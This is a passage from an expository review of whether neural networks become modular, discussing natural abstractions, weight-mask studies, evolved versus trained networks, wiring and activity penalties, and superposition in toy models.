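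Nobody has yet shown that peak selection creates the modules in a real brain. Khona told MIT News, in *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, that there might be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the grid scale does. Biologists could test this by measuring gene activity and connections across a module boundary. A sharp change would count against the model, though it might be a result of the two modules' different activity rather than the cause of the boundary.

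## Whether the structure of a task makes networks modular

Neuroscientists have to infer what a brain region is for, but engineers who train an artificial network know exactly what they are training it to do. Artificial networks are therefore a better place to test a common expectation, which is that a network will become modular because its task is. The argument has four premises:

1. The world, or at least the task, divides into nearly independent parts.
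2. A network that does well must compute those parts.
3. It computes them in separate places.
4. The parts match human concepts.
5. Therefore, a network that does well contains separate parts whose jobs people can name.

Any one of the premises could be false while the others are true. If only premise 3 is false, the network computes every part of the task but spreads each part across all its weights. If only premise 4 is false, the network is modular, but people have no words for what its modules do. Even if the conclusion is true, a module may not be understandable, because a person must also be able to describe its interface.

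### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defends versions of premises 1 and 4 in his natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail. Erik, Leon and Lawrence give the example of a computer in *Natural Abstractions*. We can ignore the movements of its electrons and follow only the voltages, or ignore the exact voltages and follow only the on–off logic, and still predict nearly everything the computer will do.

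Wentworth claims that most physical systems allow such summaries, because little of what happens in one place makes a predictable difference far away. The atoms of a gear vibrate in countless ways, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle. If *X* is the full state of the gear, *Y* the state of some distant part and *f*(*X*) the summary, then

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *f*(*X*)) ≈ 0

Once we know the summary, the remaining detail of *X* gives almost no further information about *Y*. Simon's building had the same property, since each room affected its neighbours only through its average temperature.

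The second part of the hypothesis is that many different minds will learn the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else dealing with the cat, but it gains nothing by tracking individual hairs.

A claim about most physical systems doesn't establish premise 1 for a particular task. For example, Clune and colleagues' task of reporting whether any four pixels were on had no separate parts. *The Plan*, a 2023 post about the same research programme, stresses that the problem determines which divisions are good, so nobody can simply choose one. In its illustration, a manager assumes that his team shares only the office-space budget with another team, so he doesn't consult that team before approving a machine that will shake the whole building. The story is a good warning against arbitrary divisions, but it gives no reason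 to think that every problem has a good one.

Premise 4 also needs abstractions to be distinct from one another. Erik and colleagues explain why with a gear that has rotational velocity *v* and temperature *T*. One system might track *v*, another *T*, and a third 0.7*v* + 0.3*T* or any of infinitely many other mixtures. If minds used all of them, two minds could have similar concepts that never quite matched. Wentworth answers that the abstractions minds use are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. As evidence, he points out that people can learn what someone else means by a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among a vast number of slightly different meanings.

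The main objection, defended in *Abstractions are not Natural*, is that useful abstractions depend on the observer. Commenters on *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, the post in which Wentworth set out his planned experiments, pointed out that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the same world differently. They also gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who can cross the same sea as Western ones but follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist, and the navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps.

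Wentworth replied that his hypothesis doesn't require every mind to use every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but if they acquire one, it will be the same as everyone else's. This reply can account for the navigators, since both sets of concepts could belong to one large stock. But it undermines premise 4, because if people use only part of the stock, a network may use a different part. One commenter compared this with cultures that had no concept of zero. A network may likewise have found abstractions that we haven't.

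The evidence from networks is mixed. Erik and colleagues report that image networks often learn similar circuits, and that researchers have found human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a problem from group theory and found that the networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

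Language models are poor evidence for the hypothesis, even if they turn out to contain many human concepts. As one commenter noted, a system has to learn the concepts of English speakers to predict a caption written in English. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for networks trained on human writing, but for a reason unrelated to how the physical world divides up.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists several later attempts at a mathematical theory of shared concepts and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time. The hypothesis concerns which information a mind keeps, not where it keeps it. It could be true of a network that mixed all its abstractions together in every unit, so premise 3 needs separate support.

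### Doing well without the parts

A network that adds two handwritten digits could recognise each digit and add them, or it could learn a separate template for each of the 100 possible pairs. Both methods can score perfectly if the training examples cover all 100 pairs. If 20 pairs are missing from training, the network that recognises digits has still been trained on each digit in other pairs, but the one that uses templates has none for the missing pairs. With ten digits to add, there would be 10¹⁰ combinations to memorise but only 100 cases of a particular digit in a particular position. Premise 2 is most plausible when a task has too many combinations to memorise and the test includes new ones.

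Some networks fall between these two extremes and use many overlapping rules of thumb. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from other researchers' work. A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board, but partly with very specific rules, such as one that applied only if someone had just played on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. The language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92. Such a network does well without computing the parts of the task that a person would list.

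A network that makes mistakes on a task may still compute the task's parts. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, imagine a program with separate components for colour and shape that still calls a blue circle red, because it gives blue a low prior probability. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it computes the parts and whether it does so in separate places.

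### Weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of weights instead of units. They argued that a unit can be little more than a wire that several computations share, while the weights do the work. Their method has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose one target function, such as addition, and collect examples that need only that function.
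3. Give each weight *w*ᵢ an adjustable score *l*ᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping the weight at 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)). Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9.
4. Draw a random value *b*ᵢ of 0 or 1 for each weight using these probabilities, and run the network with the weights *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.
5. Adjust the scores to reduce the network's errors on the target function plus a penalty, α Σ *l*ᵢ, that favours removing weights. (A jump from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.)
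6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above a half. These form the module for the target function.

Inverting the mask removes the module and leaves everything else, so it is a form of ablation. The mask has to either keep or remove each weight entirely, because a mask that could also rescale weights might train the network to do something new.

Masks can reveal a separation that ablating units would miss, because two modules can share units but no weights. In the network whose two units had the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, ablating either unit damaged both tasks. But if we keep only the two connections that bring *a* into the units and the two that lead from the units to the first task's output, both units have the activity *a* and the first task works perfectly. If we remove only those four connections, the units have the activities *b* and −*b*, and the second task works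 perfectly.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra signal indicated which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had partly separated the two operations without any instruction to. With only its addition weights, a feedforward network, in which signals pass straight from input to output, tended to add even when the signal indicated multiplication. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

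In a second experiment, the network had to perform the same operation twice. It received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder would have been enough if the network handled one sum at a time, so the feedforward network received one pair at a time. The LSTM could do the sums in any order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 1%.

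| Weights kept | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that module | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Module for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that module | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. The LSTM showed an almost perfect double dissociation between the two tasks even though both were addition, so its modules specialised by where the numbers came from rather than by operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is difficult because the network has to route each pair of numbers to it and each answer back to the right place. An ordinary network can only do this with the same weights that transform the numbers.

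They found a related failure with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into a sequence of moves. They first trained networks on a random sample of all kinds of command, then trained masks on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself but other verbs appeared in combinations. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", so the masks had removed weights that only those combinations needed. If a network had learned one general rule for "twice", the masks should have kept it, because the other verbs still required it.

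Lepori and colleagues used a similar method to look for two subroutines within a single task. In one version, a network saw four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth image. It could do this with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single template for the combination. For each possible detector, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask, then tested the masked network and its inverse on images that broke only one half of the rule. They repeated the test with other pairs of visual rules and with rules of grammar.

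The networks often had separate detectors for the two subroutines. Masks for one subroutine generally did better on that subroutine than on the other, and removing the weights a mask selected had the opposite effect. However, an image network trained on number and contact seemed to have a compact module for contact but to handle number more diffusely. Masks can also produce apparent modules, since training a mask is a search for weights that perform the subroutine. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, and three of the results for the image network, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from these controls.

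The two studies are compatible, because a network can separate different operations without reusing the same module each time it needs one of them. Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse modules in this way, while Lepori and colleagues tested whether they separate two different operations. Both groups had to decide in advance which functions to look for. Jonas and Kording made a similar point about processors, noting that a researcher must already know about adders to find one.

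Both studies used networks that were tiny by current standards. The language network that Lepori and colleagues studied had only four hidden layers. Later findings, such as Claude's use of rules of thumb for addition, suggest that larger models can also fail to learn one general procedure. But researchers made these findings by tracing how models produce particular answers, rather than by masking weights, so they don't show whether large models keep separate copies of the same operation.

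### The search argument

Another argument for premise 3 is the one behind modularly varying goals. When one subtask changes, only one module of a modular network has to change, so there are fewer weights to search. How much faster the network adapts depends on how search time grows with the number of weights. If the module contains a tenth of the weights and search time is proportional to their number, the modular network adapts ten times as fast. If search time grows only with the square root, it adapts about three times as fast.

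Ordinary training doesn't reward this advantage. Each step of gradient descent reduces the errors on the current examples, and two networks that give the same answers to all of them have the same errors, even if one would adapt faster to a new task. Evolution can favour adaptable organisms, at least indirectly, because their descendants compete in changed environments, but a network trained once on a fixed goal has no later generations to be selected in this way.

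Defenders of the argument could reply that the goal is never completely fixed, because each training step uses a different small batch of examples and large models learn many tasks at once. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) suggests that modularly varying goals may explain why training on several tasks has made image networks and recurrent networks more modular. A simpler explanation is that different tasks need different computations, and a network may keep some of them apart because mixing them causes errors now, not because separation would help later.

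McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery suggested that even if the goal changes, an entangled network can be fine-tuned to a change it has been exposed to before. For example, two networks might each detect a left object (*l* = 1) and a right object (*r* = 1) on a retina. The separated network has units with activities *l* and *r*, and the entangled one has units with activities *l* + *r* and *l* − *r*.

| Change to the task | Separated network | Entangled network |
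|---|---|---|
| From "L and R" to "L or R" | Change one constant in the output unit | Change one constant in the output unit |
| A new definition of a left object | Change one of the two units | Change both units |

The output unit needs only *l* + *r* for either goal, and the entangled network already has a unit that computes it. Switching back and forth between "and" and "or" therefore gives the separated network no advantage. The separated network has an advantage only when the task changes in a way the entangled network isn't tuned for, so the search argument works best for a long series of new tasks built from the same subtasks, which ordinary training provides only by chance.

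### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce exactly the same output but were created in different ways. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A user chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents of the next generation, and the program varied the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally added units. Nobody set a target. One line of descent developed left–right symmetry, then something like a face, and eventually a skull.

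Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rewriting the first in ordinary layers, replacing its weights with random ones and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The skull it produced was effectively identical to the original. Since the input is just a position, they could display the activity of every hidden unit as a picture and see how each network built the image.

The evolved network used only 24 distinct patterns. Symmetry appeared in its early layers, and different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden layers contained an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull didn't match until the output. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, but every such change in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

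Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms. It is entangled because things that ought to vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training on a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models. The network that learned addition twice was fractured in the same sense, although its two adders were hardly entangled.

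The skulls are good evidence that we can't infer a network's internal structure from its performance. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still differ under intervention. For the skulls, the observations are the colours of the pixels, and the interventions are changes to the weights.

These results are weaker evidence that training fails to capture the structure of a task, because much of the structure that Kumar and colleagues admire wasn't in the task. The picture does contain symmetry, which the trained network failed to use. But a picture of a closed mouth doesn't show that the mouth should open as a unit. People had chosen among other pictures produced by the evolved network's ancestors, whereas the other network was trained on only one image.

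The disorder might also appear only when units are examined one at a time, since combinations of units can be orderly even when individual units look chaotic. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule this out by examining combinations of units and changing the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

The step to large models is the least certain, and Kumar and colleagues discuss several reasons for caution:

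- The trained network learned a single image. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might find it easier to learn symmetry once than to learn every skull twice.
- Large models have different designs, including some that reuse the same weights in many places, and these may reduce fracture.
- Gradient descent may not be responsible. When Woolley and Stanley (2011) evolved networks towards a fixed target picture, the results had many more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals. The fixed target may matter more than the training method.
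- Some networks first memorise their examples and much later switch to a general method, a change known as grokking. It might repair fractured representations, but nobody knows how often it happens in large models.

They also offer language models' answers as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned one general method of adding, or only seen enough examples to cover both cases. Its answers can't show which, for the same reason that the picture of the skull couldn't. GPT-3's failure is ambiguous too, because a single adder would also give wrong totals if the network sometimes passed it the wrong numbers.

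### When separation is learned and when it helps

Recent theory suggests conditions under which the structure of a task might be enough to make a network modular. Johnston and Fusi argued in 2026 that specialised groups form only when a region's input is low-dimensional. If so, they would not form in many networks whose inputs are already mixed. Béna and Goodman's networks stopped specialising when their inputs were strongly correlated. The form of the input data can therefore keep a network from separating the separable parts of a task.

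Salatiello argues more generally that designers should build specialised modules for particular kinds of problem, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem applies to modular systems too. It is a reason to match the method to the problem, and modules will help only with problems that divide the way the modules do.

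If a problem divides into parts, reusing modules should improve generalisation. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that has to calculate both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all come from the same range, so *c* + *d* can be larger than any of them. A network with one multiplier would learn to multiply these larger numbers from the second calculation and could then multiply them in the first, which a network with a separate multiplier for each calculation could not do.

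Much of the evidence that modules improve generalisation comes from networks whose designers built the modules in, so it doesn't establish that networks that become modular by themselves also generalise better. Lepori and colleagues found separate subroutines but left their relation to generalisation for future work. They also found that pretraining, an earlier round of training with a different objective, made modules appear more reliably in language networks but had no apparent benefit in image networks.

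Csordás and colleagues also tested whether networks would reuse what they had already learned. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and froze the weights it used after each task. Only the first layer had to change, because once it had undone the scrambling, the later layers could have done the same job as before. Even with a fresh first layer for each task, the network learned mostly new weights while enough were free, and shared many weights between tasks only when the free ones ran out.

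## Whether costs and scarcity make networks modular

Clune and colleagues' evolved networks became modular when selection favoured fewer and shorter connections, although their goal never changed. If a cost can have this effect in evolution, it might have the same effect in training:

1. Connections, units and activity cost something.
2. When a task divides into parts, a modular network can perform it at a lower cost than an entangled one.
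3. Training finds networks with low costs.
4. Therefore, networks trained on such tasks become modular.

The first premise is true of brains. Whether it is true of an artificial network depends on what its designer puts into the loss, the number that training reduces.

### Costs in ordinary training

The simplest loss measures only the network's errors. It does not penalise strong connections or active units, and connections have no length to penalise. The designer fixes the number of units in advance, so units can be scarce, but leaving one unused does not reduce the loss.

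Training of large networks usually adds weight decay, which in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. This looks like a price on connections, but it doesn't favour separated networks. Take the network whose two units had the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and divide both by √2 so that it is fair to compare them with units that carry *a* and *b* separately:

| | Units *a* and *b* | Units (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 |
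|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared incoming weights | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute incoming weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squared activities | *a*² + *b*² | *a*² + *b*² |

Weight decay penalises one weight of 1 as much as two weights of 0.71, so it does not reward leaving a connection out. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute weights, does favour the separated network, but it is not a standard part of training. Like weight decay, a penalty on squared activity makes no difference, at least while units can have negative activity.

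### A price on distance

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues trained recurrent networks whose units had positions in space, with a penalty on long connections. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit announced in *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) that the system had developed some characteristics of human brains.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, set out the method in a follow-up from the same group. They placed 100 units in a box, five wide, five deep and four high, and trained them to reduce

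*L* = *L*_task + γ Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| *d*ᵢⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between two units and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The communicability *c*ᵢⱼ measures how easily signals can travel between them by all possible routes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If neighbours are one step apart, opposite corners of the box are 6.4 steps apart. Ignoring communicability, the penalty on a connection between opposite corners is therefore 6.4 times that on a connection of equal weight between neighbours.

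In the task, the input showed a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps. After a delay of 10 steps, it showed two possible moves, and the network had to choose the one that led closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks of spiking units, which send brief pulses as neurons do, to recognise spoken digits in English and German. They measured modularity as the highest Q they could find, using a version of Q for directed connections.

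On both tasks, Q rose during training in networks with an ordinary L1 penalty, and rose further in the spatial networks. The reported networks were over 90% accurate on the first task, where guessing would score 25%, and over 45% accurate on the digits, where guessing would score 5%. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) also describes spatially embedded networks as modular and good at their tasks. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the penalty in networks that had to forage through changing seasons. A stronger penalty made the networks more modular, and all remained highly accurate.

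The rise in Q is unsurprising, because a penalty on distance favours connections between neighbours whatever the task is, and local connections alone can produce a high Q. According to Sheeran and colleagues, the earlier spatial networks also showed mixed selectivity, so they combined modular wiring with units that responded to several variables at once.

Specialisation can also arise from training on different tasks, without a penalty on long connections. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* starts from the finding that recurrent networks trained on many tasks contain groups of units with different functions, but that the units in each group are scattered. Training that favoured local connections brought the units in each group together.

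Learning a task can also counteract the effect of spatial constraints. In Sheeran and colleagues' networks, longer connections tended to be weaker, but the correlation between length and strength weakened from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 by the end. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports a similar sequence in networks that used the geometry of a real brain. Geometry shaped these networks first, and learning the task then partly reversed its effect.

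### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons are noisy, and their firing varies more when they fire faster. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested whether such noise could make networks modular. Their task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random curve applied to one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, with all neighbouring layers fully connected. They added random noise to each unit's activity *h*, with a variance proportional to |*h*|^α. The noise is the same at all activity levels if α = 0, resembles the Poisson noise of neurons if α = 1, and has a standard deviation proportional to |*h*| if α = 2.

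To score modularity, they compared the incoming weights of every pair of units in a layer, ignoring signs and overall size, and treated units as similar if they read the same inputs. A standard calculation turns these similarities into a list of numbers (the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian), with one near zero for each separate cluster. A network that keeps the four inputs apart should have four values near zero and the rest near one, so the score was the gap between the fourth and fifth smallest values. Ignoring the overall size of a unit's incoming weights removes some of the arbitrariness of weight graphs, but rescaling a unit in the previous layer still changes the score.

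Constant noise produced no modules. With α = 1 or α = 2, the units formed four clusters, one for each input. Stronger noise made the clusters clearer but increased the network's errors.

The difference follows from how noise reaches the output. Noise with variance *v* that passes through a weight *w* adds *w*²*v* to the expected squared error. In a network with one hidden layer, the total is

Δ*L* = σ² Σ *w*² |*h*|^α

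where σ² sets the strength of the noise. If α = 0, the activities drop out and only the sum of squared weights is left, so training with constant noise is equivalent to training with weight decay. If α = 2, the cost is high wherever a strongly active unit has strong outgoing connections. Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used this sum, added up over all layers, as a penalty. They compared it with others on the same task:

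| Penalty or noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Σ *w*² (weight decay) | No modules |
| Σ \|*w*\| (L1) | Very few connections, and an unstable score |
| Σ *h*² (activity) | Modules, but many units permanently inactive |
| Σ *w*²*h*² (weighted activity) | Four modules, without the inactive units |
| Dropout of 5% of units | Modules |

Dropout works like noise with α = 2, because randomly switching off a more active unit causes a larger disturbance. Filan and colleagues had also found that dropout made networks easier to divide, and Lange and colleagues suspected that it did so by creating near-copies of units. The new result doesn't rule out copies, since units that read the same input would count as a cluster even if they all did the same thing.

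Under the weighted-activity penalty, the network's clusters depended on the task rather than always forming four channels. In one variant, the network had to mix two of the inputs before applying the curves. Its first layer then had three clusters, one of which did the mixing, and the later layers had four. When the network had to mix the inputs after applying the curves, it kept four clusters until the last layer.

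The number of examples the method needed to produce modules grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues explain that a network can learn that an output does not depend on an input only from examples that lie close together, and that the number of points needed to fill a space that densely grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If ten points were enough for one input, four inputs would need about 10,000 and eight would need about 100 million.

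With enough examples, networks trained with the penalty resisted noise better than networks trained with weight decay, and this advantage appeared along with the modules. The evidence on generalisation comes from a different experiment, in which Qian and colleagues built the separation in by hand. They trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using examples in which the inputs had the same sign, and tested them on examples with opposite signs. Networks with a separate channel for each input usually did as well on the new examples as on the old, while fully connected ones did much worse. But about two or three in every 20 separated networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well and failed on the new ones. Nobody has shown in this setting that networks made modular by the penalty would generalise as well as those built with separate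 channels.

### When one unit carries one variable

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Will Dorrell and colleagues worked out exactly when penalising activity should produce specialised units. They analysed a simple linear network that encodes several variables in the activity of its units and recovers them perfectly. The network has more units than variables, allows no negative activity, and minimises its average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. They call it modular if every unit depends on at most one variable.

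The ban on negative activity breaks the tie in the table of *a* and *b*. A unit whose weighted sum sometimes falls to −2 needs a constant of at least 2 to avoid going negative, and this constant adds to its activity on every input. The amount of activity a unit needs therefore depends on the lowest value its sum reaches.

For two variables *s*₁ and *s*₂, the cheapest network is modular if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

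[min(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂)]² + 2*w*₁*w*₂⟨*s*₁*s*₂⟩ > (*w*₁ min *s*₁)² + (*w*₂ min *s*₂)²

The angle brackets denote an average over the data. Each variable must first be shifted to have an average of zero and, if necessary, have its sign flipped so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The condition always holds if the data include every combination of the two variables' highest and lowest values.

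Suppose that each variable can be −1, 0 or 1, and compare two sets of eight examples:

| Values of (*s*₁, *s*₂) | Examples in set A | Examples in set B |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1 each | 1 each |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1 each | 2 each |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 each | 0 |

Set B has no example in which both variables are −1. The sets are otherwise closely matched. In both, each variable is −1 in three examples, 0 in two and 1 in three, and the two variables are uncorrelated.

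Two separate units, *s*₁ + 1 and *s*₂ + 1, have a total average squared activity of 3.5 in either set. If the squared activity of both is reduced by a tenth, a small mixed unit, √0.1 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *c*), can make up the difference. In set A the sum *s*₁ + *s*₂ falls to −2, so *c* must be 2 and the total rises to 3.7. In set B the sum never falls below −1, so *c* can be 1 and the total drops to 3.4. In the formula, with both weights equal to 1, the left side is 4 for set A and 1 for set B, while the right side is 2 for both. The network with the lowest total is therefore modular for A and mixed for B.

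The mixed unit makes the variables slightly harder to recover, so the sum of the squared output weights rises from 2 to about 2.02. But if the mixed unit's share is ten times smaller, the reduction in activity is ten times smaller and the increase in the squared weights is a hundred times smaller. In set B, a small enough mixed unit therefore always lowers the combined penalty on activity and weights, however heavy the penalty on weights, so the strength of that penalty doesn't appear in the condition.

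The variables aren't independent even in set A, since they are never both 0. Earlier theory had covered only independent variables. Dorrell and colleagues tested their wider condition on non-linear networks, including one that saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With non-negative units and penalties on activity and weights, different units learned the two answers. Removing corners from the joint range of the answers made the units mix the two heavily. Removing the diagonal, or correlating the answers without losing any corners, had less effect. Without the constraints, the network didn't separate the answers even when nothing had been removed from their joint range.

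The theory may also explain why two experiments that recorded grid cells had different results. Rewards distorted the cells' maps in one experiment but left them purely spatial in the other. In the first, rewards came only at fixed places, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, some rewards appeared at random places, so every combination was possible.

Dorrell and colleagues also warn that apparent mixed selectivity can be misleading. In their simulation of an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated, each unit followed only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that units following the third responded to a mixture of the other two.

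In the theory, even an extremely rare corner counts, because the network has to recover every example perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that have too few dimensions for what they need to represent. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in an image. In their simplest example, a network compresses five features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five. Each feature is absent with probability *S*, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network is

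*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where *x* lists the five features, *h* is the pair of numbers and *x*′ is the reconstruction. The same matrix *W* compresses and recovers, so each feature has one direction in the plane. The loss gives some features more importance than others.

When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. With *S* at 80%, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With *S* at 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

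Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the rest. If feature 1 is present by itself with a value of 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. A bias of −0.31 pushes the two false readings of 0.31 down to zero as well, at the price of lowering the correct reading to 0.69. (Making the directions a fifth longer, with a bias of −0.45, restores it to 1, but then smaller values read too low.)

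The same bias gives these readings when several features are present with a value of 1:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network misses them and outputs feature 2, which is absent. When all five are present, they cancel out. But if each feature is present 10% of the time and they are independent, 59% of inputs contain no features, 33% contain one and only 8% contain two or more. These errors are rare enough that representing all five features is better than representing two perfectly.

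Neither of the pentagon's two dimensions is specialised, and removing the direction of one feature also weakens others. Removing the direction of feature 1 takes away about two thirds of the signal for features 3 and 4, whereas in the network with units *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, removing the direction for *a* left *b* intact.

Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between leaving a feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, depending on how sparse and important it was. Larger networks have room for many more overlapping features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers were unsure how much of the geometry would carry over to real models, but they reported that units with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Superposition would produce this result, but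 so would other kinds of mixing.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found more direct evidence in a small but real language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units and found them much easier to interpret than the units. This fits superposition, but the researchers choose the length of the list, so that length doesn't show how many features the model has.

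### Division or sharing

Dorrell and colleagues' theory and the pentagon seem to disagree about what a network with limited resources should do because the theory penalises activity, while the pentagon has too few dimensions. Suppose that the pentagon's five features had six or more non-negative units and a penalty on activity. Any two of the features are both present in about one input in a hundred, so every corner of their joint range occurs, and the theory predicts that each feature would get its own units. This is impossible with only two dimensions. Sparsity makes sharing dimensions tolerable when there are too few, but it doesn't make networks share them when there are plenty.

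Both cases depend on which features occur together. Two features that never occur together can point in opposite directions along one dimension without being confused, whereas two that usually occur together would cancel. In set B, a missing combination likewise made a mixed unit efficient. The cases differ in how rare a combination must be before the network can neglect it. A network that has to recover everything perfectly can neglect only combinations that never occur, while one that can make occasional errors can also neglect rare ones.

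A shortage of units can also divide tasks between modules while mixing features within each module. Béna and Goodman's modules specialised when they were too small to recognise both digits. In a hypothetical network, two modules might have two dimensions each, one for a task that needs five sparse features and one for a task that needs five others. Each module could arrange its own features in a pentagon. Ablating either module would then impair only one task, but no single unit would represent only one feature.

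A penalty on the length of connections affects where they are located, and the network may or may not become modular as a result. Researchers who want interpretable networks can penalise connection length or activity, but ordinary training penalises neither. Unless a large model is trained with dropout, its main scarce resource is dimensions, so we should expect features to share them a lot. Making the model larger needn't end this sharing. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments with 400 possible features and 30 dimensions, the number of features a network learned rose in proportion to its dimensions, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. A network with twice as many dimensions learned about twice as many features, which overlapped as much as before.

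## What has been found in trained networks

Researchers have found groups of units with distinct functions in several kinds of trained network, including large language models. This is surprising if dimensions are the scarcest resource in a large model, because few units should then have only one function. Other networks look specialised only when their parts are defined as directions in their activity instead of units.

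### Networks that learn many tasks

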